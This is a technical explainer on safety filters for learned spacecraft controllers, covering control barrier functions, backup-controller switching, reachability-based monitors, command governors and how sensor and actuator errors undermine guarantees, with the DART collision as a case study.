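A check on the allowable set catches the error too late to correct it, but a check on the safe set would have rejected the extra second of thrust.

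The safe set depends on the actuators as well as the hazard. If the craft had a single thruster, on its rear face, it would have to turn around before braking. At the limit of 2° per second, half a turn takes 90 seconds, and a craft closing at 1 m/s covers 90 m in that time. With the same mass, thrust and speed, the safe distance grows from 6 m to 96 m.

### From one dimension to a real spacecraft

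To carry the stopping rule over to three dimensions, Dunlap and colleagues replace $v$ with the part of the velocity that points at the target. They also reduce the available braking by the largest acceleration that orbital motion could add:

$$a_{\max}=\frac{u_{\max}}{m}-3n^2r_{\max}-2nv_{\max}.$$

Here $u_{\max}$ is the maximum thrust on one axis, $r_{\max}$ the greatest permitted distance and $v_{\max}$ the greatest permitted speed on one axis. If these are 1 N, 1,000 m and 1 m/s, $a_{\max}$ is 0.078 m/s², and the stopping distance from 1 m/s grows from 6.0 to 6.4 m. The formula assumes this worst case everywhere, even close to the target, where most of the extra acceleration disappears.

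The speed limit needs a similar check. As a craft approaches at speed $v$, the permitted speed falls at a rate of $\nu_1v$, so the thruster must be able to brake at least that hard while also counteracting orbital motion. With the 2023 values, this requires at most 0.008 m/s², about a tenth of what the thruster can deliver, so any craft within the speed limit can stay within it.

*Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues, 2021) does not prove that the spacecraft can always keep its distance-based speed limit. The study allows higher speeds and distances up to 10 km, for which its condition requires an acceleration of 0.29 m/s². It compares this figure with the craft's 1 N thrust without dividing by its 12 kg mass. The craft can manage only 0.083 m/s², so it does not meet the condition. It may still be able to keep the limit, because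 a separate cap of 10 m/s on each axis rules out the 41 m/s that the condition assumes at 10 km, but the published proof does not show this. The 2023 version divides by the mass.

A spacecraft may be able to keep each limit on its own but not all of them together. McQuinn and colleagues simulated 5,000 runs that started within every limit, with perfect measurements and no disturbances, and in 84 of them the craft later broke at least one limit. It broke the Sun-exclusion limit most often. Failures clustered in runs where a reaction wheel started near its top speed, probably because the wheel could not speed up enough to turn the craft away in time.

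In the 2023 study, a similar problem arose when five inspector spacecraft each had their own filter. The rule for each limit assumed that a craft could use its full thrust for that limit alone. This was false when two limits required thrust in different directions, and 9% of 2,000 runs failed. A single filter that controlled all five craft together had no failures.

### Computing a safe set

In principle, reachability analysis solves the joint problem. It excludes the states that break a limit and every state from which all allowed commands lead to one. The remaining states form the safe set. The usual numerical methods compute this set on a grid, which grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 points per variable, the stopping problem needs 10,000 points. Position and velocity in three dimensions need a trillion, and adding attitude and rotation rate brings the total to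 $10^{24}$. Including wheel speeds, temperature and battery charge would multiply it further.

Engineers therefore settle for a smaller set that they can prove safe. A set works if all its states obey the limits and some allowed command always keeps the craft inside it. Some of these sets come directly from orbital mechanics. *Fast, Safe, and Propellant-Efficient Spacecraft Planning under Clohessy-Wiltshire-Hill Dynamics* (2016) uses circular orbits that do not cross the keep-out zone. Ignoring small disturbances, a craft on one of these orbits stays safe without thrust. Any state from which the craft can reach such an orbit without breaking a limit is therefore also safe.

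Such limits can also be derived algebraically. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) replaces a docking speed limit with a slightly stricter polynomial one, $\|v\|^2\le\nu_0^2+\nu_1^2\|p\|^2$, which is easier to handle in a proof but lowers the permitted speed by up to 29%. The paper proves that the craft stays within the limit forever, but only in a docking model with unlimited thrust. With $\nu_1=0.5$ per second, the original limit allows a craft 1 m away to close at 0.7 m/s, but the craft must then brake at 0.35 m/s² to stay within it. The limited actuator that the paper considers separately delivers at most 0.2 m/s², so it could not keep the craft within the original limit from that state.

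A third approach starts with a small set of states proven safe and enlarges it in flight. In *Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Attitude Control Under Nondeterministic Assumptions*, Abate, Mote and colleagues (2022) sought to keep a spacecraft's line of sight within a fixed angle despite limited torque and unknown but bounded disturbances. They note that there is no general method for finding safe sets for such systems. They first proved that a backup controller could hold the spacecraft inside a small set of states. During operation, their software computes boxes containing every state the spacecraft could reach under that controller. If all the boxes obey the limit and the last one lies inside the small set, the current state is safe. Many reachability methods are too slow for this, but theirs took about a millisecond on a ground test platform whose control loop ran ten times a second.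 Because the boxes are larger than the true reachable sets, the method rejects some safe states.

### What caution costs the mission

Every approximation in these methods errs towards rejecting safe states, which engineers call conservatism. This makes the filter intervene unnecessarily. For instance, adding a 10° buffer around a 30° Sun cone raises the share of the sky closed to the camera from 6.7% to 11.7%.

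Conservative speed limits lengthen the approach. If orbital motion is ignored, a craft that only had to stop at the keep-out sphere could cover the last 90 m in about 66 seconds. Under the 2023 speed limit, it needs at least five minutes. In the 2024 study, the limit rises almost four times as steeply with distance, which cuts the minimum to under three minutes. However, a slower approach leaves more time to notice a fault and makes any collision gentler.

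Enforcing limits can also increase fuel use. In the 2024 study by Dunlap and colleagues, policies trained and tested without a filter completed the inspection in about 3,030 seconds with 10.9 m/s of velocity change, but broke at least one limit in 4.7% of time steps. Policies trained and tested with a filter reduced that to 0.2% and never entered the keep-out sphere, but took about 230 seconds longer and used 15.9 m/s. Some of the difference may come from what the policies learned rather than from the limits. The extra 5 m/s would be a quarter of the 20 m/s fuel budget in the 2023 study.

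## Building the filter that checks each command

In every control cycle, a safety filter receives the spacecraft's estimated state $x$ and the policy's desired command $u_{\text{des}}$, then sends the actuators a command $u_{\text{act}}$ that keeps the craft in its safe set. Engineers choose between two ways to check safety and two ways to intervene, which gives four kinds of filter. An explicit monitor evaluates a formula for the safe set, while an implicit monitor predicts where a backup controller would take the craft. When a command is unsafe, the filter can switch to the backup controller or change the command just enough to make it safe.

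The straight-line approach from the previous section shows how they differ. A 12 kg craft with a 1 N thruster closes on a keep-out sphere at speed $v$ from a distance $d$, and can brake at $a=0.083$ m/s². Define

$$h=d-\frac{v^2}{2a}\quad\text{when } v>0,\qquad h=d\quad\text{when } v\le 0.$$

This $h$ is the distance the craft would have left after an emergency stop, and the safe set is every state with $h\ge0$. A craft 10 m away and moving at 1 m/s needs 6 m to stop, so $h=4$ m.

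### Switching to a backup controller

The oldest design is the Simplex architecture, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University described in 1996. It surrounds an unverified controller with three simpler parts: a backup controller, a monitor that watches for an approaching violation, and decision logic that selects which controller drives the actuators. With an explicit monitor, the filter runs this algorithm in each cycle:

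1. Predict the state one cycle ahead if the actuators carry out $u_{\text{des}}$.
2. If $h\ge0$ in the predicted state, send $u_{\text{des}}$.
3. Otherwise, send the backup controller's command $u_b$.

If the spacecraft starts a cycle in the safe set, it also ends the cycle there, so the guarantee carries over to the next cycle. The filter accepts a command only after checking that it will keep the spacecraft in the set. If the filter rejects the command, the backup controller is designed to keep the spacecraft there.

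Suppose the policy always outputs a command for 1 N of thrust towards the target. From 10 m away at 1 m/s, one second of thrust would bring the craft to 8.96 m at 1.083 m/s. It could still stop with 1.92 m to spare, so the filter accepts the command. After another second of thrust, the craft would be 7.83 m away but would need 8.17 m to stop, so the filter rejects that command and brakes with the full 1 N.

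After a few seconds of braking, the policy's request may pass the check again, and control then switches back and forth between the policy and the backup controller, which engineers call chattering. If the backup controller always thrusts away from the target at full power, the thruster fires at 1 N in one direction or the other in every cycle, even when the craft is hovering at the edge of the sphere. This would use up the 20 m/s fuel allowance from the 2023 inspection study in four minutes. A backup controller that brakes to a stop and then holds position wastes much less fuel.

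Another remedy is latching, in which the backup controller keeps control until the craft meets a separate release condition. The F-16's collision-avoidance system, for example, holds its recovery manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the terrain. Dunlap and colleagues arrange such measures in order of severity. The policy is plan A, and a filter that returns control immediately is plan B. If plan B is not enough, or an operator wants to investigate strange behaviour, plan C latches the backup controller. Plan D is the satellite's safe mode.

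Some designs skip the one-cycle prediction and switch to the backup controller as soon as $h$ falls below a small buffer. One example in the tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues prints this condition with the inequality reversed, which would engage the backup controller everywhere except near the boundary. The tutorial's step-by-step algorithms state the condition correctly.

### Predicting an escape

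For most combinations of limits, nobody has a formula for the safe set. An implicit monitor, like the one Abate and colleagues built for attitude control, needs only a small proven set, called the backup set, and a backup controller that can reach it. The filter then tests each command by checking that an escape would still exist afterwards:

1. Predict the state one cycle ahead under $u_{\text{des}}$.
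2. From that state, simulate the backup controller for $N$ more cycles.
3. If every simulated state obeys every limit and the last one lies in the backup set, send $u_{\text{des}}$.
4. Otherwise, send $u_b$.

In the stopping problem, the backup controller is full braking, and the backup set is every state in which the craft is outside the sphere and either at rest or moving away from it. After the policy's first second of thrust, the simulated craft brakes for 13 seconds and stops 1.92 m outside the sphere. The filter therefore accepts the command, which matches the formula's result.

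The condition on the last state is essential. If the filter simulated only five seconds of braking and checked only that the craft stayed outside the sphere, it would also accept the policy's second request. After those five seconds, the craft is still 3.04 m away, but it is closing at 0.75 m/s and needs 3.38 m to stop.

A spacecraft that stops near another one soon drifts because of orbital motion, so Dunlap and colleagues' backup set consists of ellipses around the target that the craft can follow without thrust.

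Engineers do not have to trust the backup controller in this design, because every accepted command comes with an escape trajectory that the monitor has already checked. If the backup controller fails to find a new trajectory, the craft can follow the last checked one. The backup controller could therefore be a complicated optimiser or even another neural network. The prediction is the weak point, because the effects of model and sensor errors grow with the length of the simulated escape.

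### Making the smallest safe change

Switching discards the policy's whole command, even when a slight reduction in thrust would be enough. An optimisation-based filter looks for the safe command closest to the one the policy requested. To do this it needs to know how each possible command would change $h$. Write the spacecraft's motion as

$$\dot x=f(x)+g(x)\,u,$$

where $f(x)$ is the rate at which the state changes without any command and $g(x)$ describes the effect of the command $u$. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

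$$\nabla h(x)^{\top}\bigl(f(x)+g(x)\,u\bigr)+\alpha\bigl(h(x)\bigr)\ge 0 .$$

The gradient $\nabla h$ lists how $h$ changes with each variable in the state, so the first term is $\dot h$, the rate at which $h$ changes under the command. The function $\alpha$ is zero at zero and rises with $h$. A common choice is $\alpha(h)=\gamma h$, where $\gamma$ is called the decay rate. The condition lets $h$ fall quickly when the craft has plenty of margin and does not let it fall at the boundary. If every state in the safe set has at least one allowed command that satisfies the condition, $h$ is a control barrier function (CBF).

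The filter then solves

$$u_{\text{act}}=\arg\min_{u\in U}\ \|u-u_{\text{des}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h(x)^{\top}\bigl(f(x)+g(x)\,u\bigr)+\gamma h(x)\ge 0 .$$

Here $U$ is the set of commands that the actuators can deliver, and $\|u-u_{\text{des}}\|^2$ is the squared difference from the request. The state is known when the filter runs, so the condition is linear in $u$. If simple upper and lower bounds describe $U$, the problem is a quadratic program, a type that standard solvers handle quickly and reliably. The explicit optimisation filter therefore works as follows:

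1. Evaluate $h$, its gradient, $f$ and $g$ at the current state.
2. Solve the quadratic program.
3. Send the solution to the actuators.

In the stopping problem, let $u$ be the thrust towards the target, so that braking is negative, and let $u_{\max}=ma=1$ N. With $\dot d=-v$ and $\dot v=u/m$,

$$\dot h=-v-\frac{v}{a}\cdot\frac{u}{m}=-v\left(1+\frac{u}{u_{\max}}\right),$$

and for an approaching craft the CBF condition becomes

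$$u\le u_{\max}\left(\frac{\gamma h}{v}-1\right).$$

At 10 m and 1 m/s, $h$ is 4 m. With $\gamma=0.2$ per second, the limit is $0.2\times4-1=-0.2$ N, so the filter turns a request for 1 N towards the target into 0.2 N of braking. At 20 m and the same speed, $h$ is 14 m and the limit is 1.8 N, which is more than the thruster can produce, so the request passes unchanged.

Between these cases the filter intervenes gradually. At 1 m/s, it begins to reduce a 1 N command at 16 m, allows no thrust towards the target inside 11 m, and applies full braking only at 6 m. If the policy keeps commanding 1 N from the 10 m starting point and the filter recalculates once a second, the braking grows from 0.2 N to 0.35 N and then 0.46 N. The switching filter applied the policy's full 1 N for the first second and then reversed the thrust.

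The decay rate sets how early the filter intervenes. At 1 m/s, the filter first intervenes 8 m from the sphere with a rate of 1 per second, and 46 m from it with a rate of 0.05 per second. Engineers can lower the rate to get an earlier, gentler correction, or raise it to get a later, more abrupt one.

### Why the filter always has an answer

A quadratic program works only if some command satisfies its conditions. In the stopping problem, full braking, $u=-u_{\max}$, always does. When the craft is approaching, full braking gives $\dot h=0$, so the condition reduces to $\gamma h\ge0$, which holds throughout the safe set. If the craft is at rest or moving away, $h=d$ and $\dot h=-v\ge0$, so every command passes.

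This works because $h$ already accounts for the stopping distance. If the engineer had used the raw limit, $h=d$, then $\dot h=-v$ would not contain the thrust. At 4 m and 1 m/s the condition would be $-1+0.8\ge0$, which is false, and no command could make it true at that instant. A limit on position or pointing angle therefore needs a term for speed to serve as a CBF for thrust or torque.

For a limit on spin, the safe command is even simpler. A rigid body turning freely keeps its rotational energy, so a filter that caps this energy can always command zero torque. But the energy cap may be much stricter than the actual limit. Hobbs and colleagues simulated a satellite with moments of inertia of 12, 12 and 5 kg m² and a maximum rotation rate of 1 radian per second. The largest energy cap that enforces this maximum in every direction permits only 0.65 radians per second about either of the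 two axes with larger moments.

### Optimising over a predicted escape

An implicit monitor can recover some of the states that such a formula excludes. The implicit optimisation filter combines a simulated escape with a quadratic program:

1. From the current state, simulate the backup controller until it should have reached the backup set.
2. For each simulated state, calculate how it would shift if the current state shifted slightly.
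3. Write a CBF-type condition that keeps each simulated state within the limits, and another that keeps the last one in the backup set.
4. Solve the quadratic program with all these conditions, and send $u_b$ if it has no solution.

Let $c(x)\ge0$ be a limit, $x_j$ the simulated state at step $j$, and $S_j$ the matrix of shifts from step 2. The condition for step $j$ is

$$\nabla c(x_j)^{\top}S_j\bigl(f(x)+g(x)\,u\bigr)+\alpha\bigl(c(x_j)\bigr)\ge0 .$$

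The filter calculates how the present command would change the margin at a later point on the escape path. For the spinning satellite, Hobbs and colleagues used the energy cap as the backup set and simulated three seconds of a torque that damps the rotation. The filter could then let the satellite spin faster than the cap allowed, as long as the damping torque could bring it back under the cap in time without breaking the limit on the way.

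The matrix $S_j$ is expensive. A model with position, velocity, a quaternion and rotation rates has 13 variables, so the filter has to update 169 extra numbers at every step of every prediction. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, avoid this with a filter that blends the two commands:

$$u_{\text{act}}=(1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{des}}+\lambda\,u_b .$$

The filter simulates the escape and raises $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 as the margin shrinks, so it needs neither the matrix nor an optimiser. The team tested it on a modified F-16 in fourteen scenarios over five flights, with limits on g-force, altitude and position. The aircraft stayed within every limit, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. The drawback of blending is that a single $\lambda$ moves every part of the command towards the backup, including parts unrelated to the hazard.

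### Four filters on the same docking approach

Dunlap and colleagues compared the four basic kinds in a three-dimensional docking simulation with no keep-out sphere. The same 12 kg craft started 9.85 km from its target at 0.87 m/s. It had to obey both the distance-based speed limit and the cap of 10 m/s on each axis. The distance-based limit is stricter than the cap only in the last few kilometres.

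The team used an aggressive linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) instead of a learned policy. An LQR is a classical controller that minimises a weighted sum of error and control effort. This one did not account for the limits and broke them when it flew without a filter. All four filters kept the craft within the limits from the same starting state. The table gives computing times averaged over 100 simulations, as multiples of the fastest time.

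| Filter | Behaviour near the limits | Relative computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit switching | Held the craft on the limit | 1.00 |
| Explicit optimisation | Intervened earlier and kept it off the limit | 3.25 |
| Implicit switching | Chattered between the two controllers | 11.31 |
| Implicit optimisation | Looked identical to explicit optimisation | 13.33 |

Prediction added more computing time than optimisation did, although the implicit filters looked only five seconds ahead. This craft needs two minutes to stop from 10 m/s, so predicting its motion until it stopped would take 24 times as many steps. A short horizon may be enough for a speed limit, which the craft breaks as soon as it goes too fast, but the stopping example shows that it is not enough for a keep-out sphere.

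The comparison is also weaker evidence about switching than it appears, because the two switching filters had different backup controllers. The explicit filter's backup calculated the command that would hold the craft exactly on the limit, which is already close to a minimal correction. The implicit filter's backup steered towards a distant ellipse. That choice of backup may have contributed as much to the chattering as the implicit monitor did.

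Dunlap and colleagues recommend explicit monitors wherever engineers can define a safe set, switching where computing power is limited, and optimisation for real operations if the processor can run it. They give only relative run times, so their results do not show whether a particular flight computer could run the slowest filter.

### A telescope that must avoid the Sun

In the University of Würzburg study *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Reorientation with Pointing Keep-Out Constraint*, Yang and Ben-Larbi (2026) trained a network for a harder task, turning a simulated spacecraft without letting its telescope point into a forbidden cone. The network set the torque directly, ten times a second, up to 2 N m on each axis.

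Training began without the cone. The second phase placed a cone with a half-angle of 15° to 30° across the shortest path to the target and added a penalty for approaching or entering it. Each step inside the cone lost 10 points, while each step holding the target attitude earned about 10. Before discounting, the extra reward from a shortcut through the cone would roughly offset the penalty if the telescope reached its target as many steps sooner as it spent inside. The study does not show that the policy learned to take such shortcuts.

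The filter came from earlier work by Joseph Breeden and Dimitra Panagou. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the telescope and the centre of the cone, and $\theta_F$ the cone's half-angle. The quantity $c=\cos\theta_F-\cos\theta$ is positive outside the cone. With the signs turned round to match the convention used here, the barrier function for an approaching telescope is

$$h=c-\frac{\dot c^{\,2}}{2\mu},$$

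which is the stopping rule again, with $\mu$ in place of the braking acceleration. A smaller $\mu$ assumes weaker brakes. For example, 10° outside a 25° cone, $\mu=0.0025$ lets the telescope approach at up to 2.1° per second, and $\mu=0.0001$ at only 0.42° per second. The filter also keeps small margins to cover motion between its updates.

Yang and Ben-Larbi ran the same policy 10,000 times with each setting. The settling times below leave out runs that never settled.

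| Result | Policy alone | Filter, $\mu=0.0025$ | Filter, $\mu=0.0001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that entered the cone | 2.66% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean time to settle | 27.8 s | 28.5 s | 37.2 s |
| Runs that never settled | 0.32% | 0.22% | 0.70% |

The penalty taught the policy to avoid the cone in most runs but left 266 violations. The filter removed them all. With the larger $\mu$, it lengthened the average turn by less than a second and slightly reduced the control effort. The badly tuned filter was equally safe but made the turn a third longer and more than doubled the share of runs that never reached the target.

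A filter does not guarantee that a policy will complete its task. With $\mu=0.0025$, 0.22% of runs still ended with the telescope stuck at a steady error or circling some other direction. Yang and Ben-Larbi checked these runs and attributed the failures to the policy.

On their own, 10,000 runs without a violation would show only that the violation rate was below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. The proof behind the filter is stronger evidence, and the simulation supports that proof but does not extend it. The simulation included one cone and no disturbances, and used the same moments of inertia as training.

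### A network that imitates an optimiser

Meinert, Baldauf and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Guaranteed Imitation Learning from Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, put a similar filter behind a network trained by imitation rather than by RL. The network copied an expert controller that, in every cycle, plans a short sequence of commands and applies only the first. Because a filter checks only the command, the result is relevant to RL policies too.

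The simulated craft had to fly around a 10 m keep-out sphere to a holding point 15 m from its target. It then had to enter the sphere through a narrow corridor, a cone with a half-angle of 3°, and stop 2.3 m from the target. The filter looked one step ahead and solved

$$\min_{u\in U,\ \delta}\ \|u-u_{\text{des}}\|^2+p\,\delta^2$$

subject to a hard CBF condition for the sphere or the corridor and a soft condition for stability. The stability condition uses a Lyapunov function, like the one in the PD proof, and asks for it to decrease. The variable $\delta$ measures how far the command falls short of that, and the weight $p$ sets the price. Safety therefore takes priority, and the craft makes progress towards the holding point when it can.

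Five controllers attempted the task from the same starting point:

- The planner with only the raw position limit reached a state where it could find no command that satisfied both the keep-out limit and the thrust limit.
- An LQR with the filter stayed safe but slid along the edge of the safe set, with large corrections and a chattering command.
- The expert planner, with CBF conditions built in, flew well but sometimes took longer than the 0.1-second control cycle to compute.
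- A network that had only copied the expert left the corridor and did not settle at the holding points.
- A network trained with extra terms for safety and stability, followed by the filter, kept the limits and settled. Its path was slightly longer than the expert's, and it ran within the cycle even on a small microcontroller.

The filter's barrier functions again have the form of the stopping rule:

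$$H=h+\frac{|\dot h|\,\dot h}{2u_{\max}} .$$

For a straight-line distance, this is correct if $u_{\max}$ is the greatest braking acceleration. But for the corridor, $h$ is the difference between two cosines, and a thruster changes that difference much more slowly than it changes the craft's velocity. Suppose a craft is 10 m from the target, halfway between the corridor's centre line and its edge. With the paper's limit of 0.082 m/s² as $u_{\max}$, the formula classifies the craft as safe even if it is moving sideways at almost 5 m/s, but the thrusters could stop it before the edge only if it were moving at less than about 0.25 m/s. The filter worked in the cases tested in simulation, but the published formula does not guarantee an admissible command everywhere in the corridor's claimed safe set.

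### Choosing between them

Engineers can measure how intrusive a filter is by counting its interventions, adding up how much it changes the commands, or checking how close the system gets to the limit before the filter acts. These measures can disagree. In the stopping problem, the CBF filter begins to act at 16 m and makes small corrections, while the switching filter allows full thrust for longer and then takes over completely. An operator collecting images might prefer a few abrupt interruptions to a long series of slight disturbances.

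Unnecessary interventions can lead human operators to disable the filter. One pilot told researchers studying the F-16 system that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch it off. Its designers therefore put doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. On a spacecraft, doing no harm requires interlocks. A sudden escape burn could cause damage while a robot arm is holding another satellite, so the decision logic must account for the arm as well as the trajectory.

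Optimisation usually reduces chattering because the correction grows gradually with the danger. Hobbs and colleagues say it eliminates chattering. In the study by Meinert and colleagues, however, the LQR still chattered behind an optimisation filter because it kept commanding motion into regions the filter blocked. Smooth control depends on the policy as well as the filter, and a policy that respects the limits most of the time leaves the filter less to correct.

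When a filter must enforce several limits at once, optimisation has one advantage, because each limit adds a condition to the quadratic program. A switching filter with a separate recovery for each limit has to select which recovery to use. One experimental aircraft system deals with the most urgent danger first, so it may leave its permitted area while avoiding the ground.

Adding conditions to the filter can leave no command that meets them all, as the failures in the 2023 inspection study by Dunlap and colleagues showed. Even if engineers soften the less important conditions, they still need to prove that the hard ones can all be met at once. An implicit monitor helps here because it simulates one escape and checks every limit along it, so an accepted command always leaves at least one sequence of commands that satisfies every limit.

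A switch and a fixed backup manoeuvre are also simpler than an optimiser, which makes them easier to verify. The first standard for run-time assurance on unmanned aircraft, ASTM F3269, followed the Simplex design, but its second edition allows other filters.

### When the filter can change only the waypoint

All these filters assume access to the thrust or torque command. A command governor needs access only to the waypoint, and works by predicting how the spacecraft and its tracking controller will respond together:

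1. Simulate the response to a candidate waypoint, held fixed from now on.
2. Among the candidates whose whole response obeys the limits, send the one closest to the policy's request.
3. If no new candidate passes, keep the previous waypoint.

Step 3 is always available in the model because the governor has already checked that the craft can keep the previous waypoint indefinitely. The tracking controller therefore does the same job as the backup controller in an implicit filter.

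Suppose a tracking controller overshoots by 10% of each move, and a craft at rest 20 m from a keep-out sphere receives a waypoint 1 m from it. The waypoint is safe, but the 19 m move overshoots by 1.9 m and carries the craft 0.9 m into the sphere. A governor would first send a waypoint 1.82 m from the sphere, so the overshoot just reaches the edge. As the craft slows, the governor can move the waypoint in to 1 m.

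A simpler version, the reference governor, considers only waypoints on the line between the previous waypoint and the requested one. A variant for rendezvous, the time-shift governor, has the craft follow a point ahead of or behind the target in its orbit and gradually reduces the gap. Meinert and colleagues mention a neural-network version but note that it does not handle keep-out zones.

Governors can also get stuck. If the Sun lies directly between a camera's current direction and its target, a reference governor stops the camera at the edge of the forbidden cone and holds it there, because any further step along that line is unsafe. This protects the camera, but the policy has to request a waypoint off to one side to finish the turn.

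## Finding the assumptions on which the filter's guarantee rests

A safety filter guarantees that the spacecraft will stay within every listed limit for as long as the filter runs, provided that the spacecraft starts in the safe set and that the model of its motion, the state estimate, the actuators, the timing and the filter's own code all match the proof's assumptions. The guarantee therefore depends on everything on board that affects control except the policy. If any of those parts differs from what the proof assumes, the spacecraft can break a limit while the filter passes every command as safe.

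### How small errors add up

Take the 12 kg craft closing on a keep-out sphere at $v=1$ m/s, able to brake at $a=0.083$ m/s². The policy requests one more second of full thrust towards the sphere. To grant that request and still stop in time, with $T=1$ s, the craft needs a distance of

$$D=vT+\tfrac12aT^2+\frac{(v+aT)^2}{2a}=1.04+7.04\approx8.1\ \text{m}.$$

Now suppose that the range reading is 0.5 m too long, the speed reading is 0.05 m/s too low, and the braking thrusters deliver 20% less than their rated thrust. The thrusters that speed the craft up still work normally. The distance needed becomes

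$$D'=0.5+(1.05+0.04)+\frac{(1.05+0.083)^2}{2\times0.8\times0.083}=0.5+1.09+9.63\approx11.2\ \text{m}.$$

A filter that did not allow for these errors would accept the request at a reading of 9 m. The craft would then brake as hard as it could and still enter the sphere at 0.54 m/s.

The weak brakes add the most distance, 1.8 m on their own, compared with 0.7 m for the speed error and 0.5 m for the range error. A fixed buffer of 3.1 m would cover all three at this speed, but at 2 m/s the same errors add 8.6 m. Engineers therefore put the errors into the formula for the safe set instead of adding a constant to the result.

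### Disturbances the model leaves out

A robust control barrier function allows for an unknown push $w$ that stays within a known set $W$. With $g_w(x)$ for the effect of the push on the state, the filter accepts only commands that satisfy

$$\nabla h(x)^{\top}\bigl(f(x)+g(x)u+g_w(x)w\bigr)+\alpha\bigl(h(x)\bigr)\ge0\quad\text{for every } w\in W .$$

Because the expression is linear in $w$, if $W$ is a box the filter can verify the condition for every $w$ in $W$ by checking only the corners. Three separately bounded forces give a box with eight corners.

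In the stopping problem, an unknown acceleration of up to $\bar w$ towards the sphere can leave only $a-\bar w$ for braking, so the barrier becomes $h=d-v^2/(2(a-\bar w))$. If $\bar w$ is 20% of $a$, the craft needs 7.5 m instead of 6 m to stop from 1 m/s. That allowance covers a steady push of 0.2 N or a 20% loss of braking thrust, but not both at once.

The guarantee no longer holds if the real disturbance exceeds the bound, which is also true for the attitude filter of Abate and colleagues. InnoCube's unexpected magnetism causes the kind of torque that a designer could leave out of such a bound. That torque would appear in telemetry as a persistent difference between the model's predicted acceleration and the measured acceleration.

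A generous bound on the disturbance can also make the filter too restrictive. Breeden and Panagou (2021), in *Guaranteed Safe Spacecraft Docking with Control Barrier Functions*, point out that a robust barrier always allows for the worst disturbance, so when the actual disturbance is small, it keeps the spacecraft out of states that are safe. An observer can make some of these states available again by estimating the current disturbance from the prediction error. The filter then allows for that estimate plus the observer's maximum error. If the estimate is zero and the maximum error is 5% of $a$, the stopping distance falls from 7.5 m to 6.3 m. *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2025) applies the idea to filters that predict an escape. With an observer, the guarantee rests on an assumption about the observer's accuracy rather than the size of the disturbance.

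### Wrong navigation data: the DART collision

Engineers can allow for errors in the state estimate in a similar way, by calculating the margin for the worst state that fits the readings. With $\hat d$ and $\hat v$ for the readings and $\varepsilon_d$ and $\varepsilon_v$ for their largest errors, the barrier for an approaching craft is

$$h=(\hat d-\varepsilon_d)-\frac{(\hat v+\varepsilon_v)^2}{2a}.$$

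At a reading of 10 m and 1 m/s, the errors from the example cut the margin from 4 m to 2.9 m. The 2.9 m margin holds only while the errors stay within their bounds.

NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* describes what can happen when such assumptions do not hold. DART, launched in April 2005, was meant to approach an older satellite called MUBLCOM without help from the ground. It followed a pre-programmed sequence rather than a learned controller, and it had a separate collision-avoidance function. Less than 11 hours into the mission, it collided with MUBLCOM.

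The trouble began in the navigation software, which combined its own predictions of position and velocity with sensor measurements. When the two disagreed too much, the software discarded its estimate and restarted from the main GPS receiver. That receiver's velocity was wrong by about 0.6 m/s, so each new estimate drifted away from the measurements until the software reset again. This happened roughly every three minutes throughout the mission. The design requirements allowed velocity errors of up to 2 m/s, but the software failed with an error smaller than that. Simulations before launch missed the problem because the simulated receiver measured velocity perfectly.

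DART was supposed to start using range measurements from a laser sensor after flying through an imaginary sphere, 6.3 m in radius, 200 m behind MUBLCOM. It missed the sphere by less than 2 m. The laser sensor continued to supply the direction to MUBLCOM but never the range, so DART steered accurately towards the satellite without a reliable estimate of its range.

The collision-avoidance function used the same navigation data as the guidance system. It activated 83 seconds before impact, but its data were too inaccurate for it to prevent the collision. When the two spacecraft touched, DART was closing at 1.5 m/s, while its navigation data showed it 130 m away and retreating at 0.3 m/s. No sensible allowance for error would have covered that difference. Given the navigation figures, the stopping filter would calculate a margin of 130 m and pass any command.

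A log of the filter's margin would therefore have shown no problem until impact. The signs of trouble were the repeated resets and propellant use far above plan. Ground operators saw the irregular navigation and the falling fuel level, but DART could not receive commands.

Hobbs and colleagues recommend software checks for missing "heartbeat" signals and for values outside a reasonable range. Both are easy to implement, but a range check alone would have accepted 130 m and 0.3 m/s, which are reasonable values. Counting resets would have worked better. NASA's investigators recommended that future rendezvous craft carry collision-avoidance sensing that is completely independent of the main navigation sensors. They also found that DART's failure analysis had considered navigation components that stopped working but not components that worked badly.

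The F-16 system blocks automatic recoveries when a supporting subsystem has failed, so that a faulty inertial sensor cannot make the aircraft roll upside down and pull into the ground. The pilot is still flying the F-16, but on a spacecraft, blocking the filter would leave the network unsupervised. The monitor's bad-data signal must therefore also disconnect the network and start an action that needs little navigation, such as staying on a drift path that the software checked before the data went bad.

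### Actuators that respond late or weakly

A loss of thrust shrinks the safe set immediately. A craft 6.5 m from the sphere at 1 m/s is inside the set with full braking but outside it with 80% of that braking. Detecting the fault a moment later does not help, because the craft can no longer stop in time. Before the approach starts, engineers therefore have to calculate the safe set for the largest loss of thrust they consider credible. Fault detection is still useful for faults that develop further out, where the filter can switch to a stricter barrier while the craft has room to satisfy it.

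Weak braking thrusters are also hard to detect because they don't fire while the craft is speeding up, so an observer monitoring its motion then gets no data about them. A short test firing at a safe distance would reveal the loss of thrust.

Besides the start-up delay of up to about 20 seconds, InnoCube's wheels sometimes failed to respond near zero speed. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) reports that comparing commands, wheel speeds and attitude in the telemetry distinguished these late responses from measurement spikes. When a wheel responds late, both its speed and the attitude stay unchanged after a command, whereas a spike changes the attitude reading without affecting the wheel. A 20-second delay was tolerable for a satellite that was only pointing, but a craft approaching the sphere at 1 m/s would travel another 20 m before braking.

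### The gap between checks

The filter enforces the CBF condition only at the instant of each check, but the actuators hold the command until the next check. Suppose the stopping filter runs once a second with a decay rate of 2 per second. At 6.5 m and 1 m/s, the margin is 0.5 m and the condition permits zero thrust. The craft coasts for a second and is then 5.5 m away, but it needs 6 m to stop. A filter running continuously would have commanded braking almost at once. Keeping the decay rate times the cycle length below 1 prevents this particular failure.

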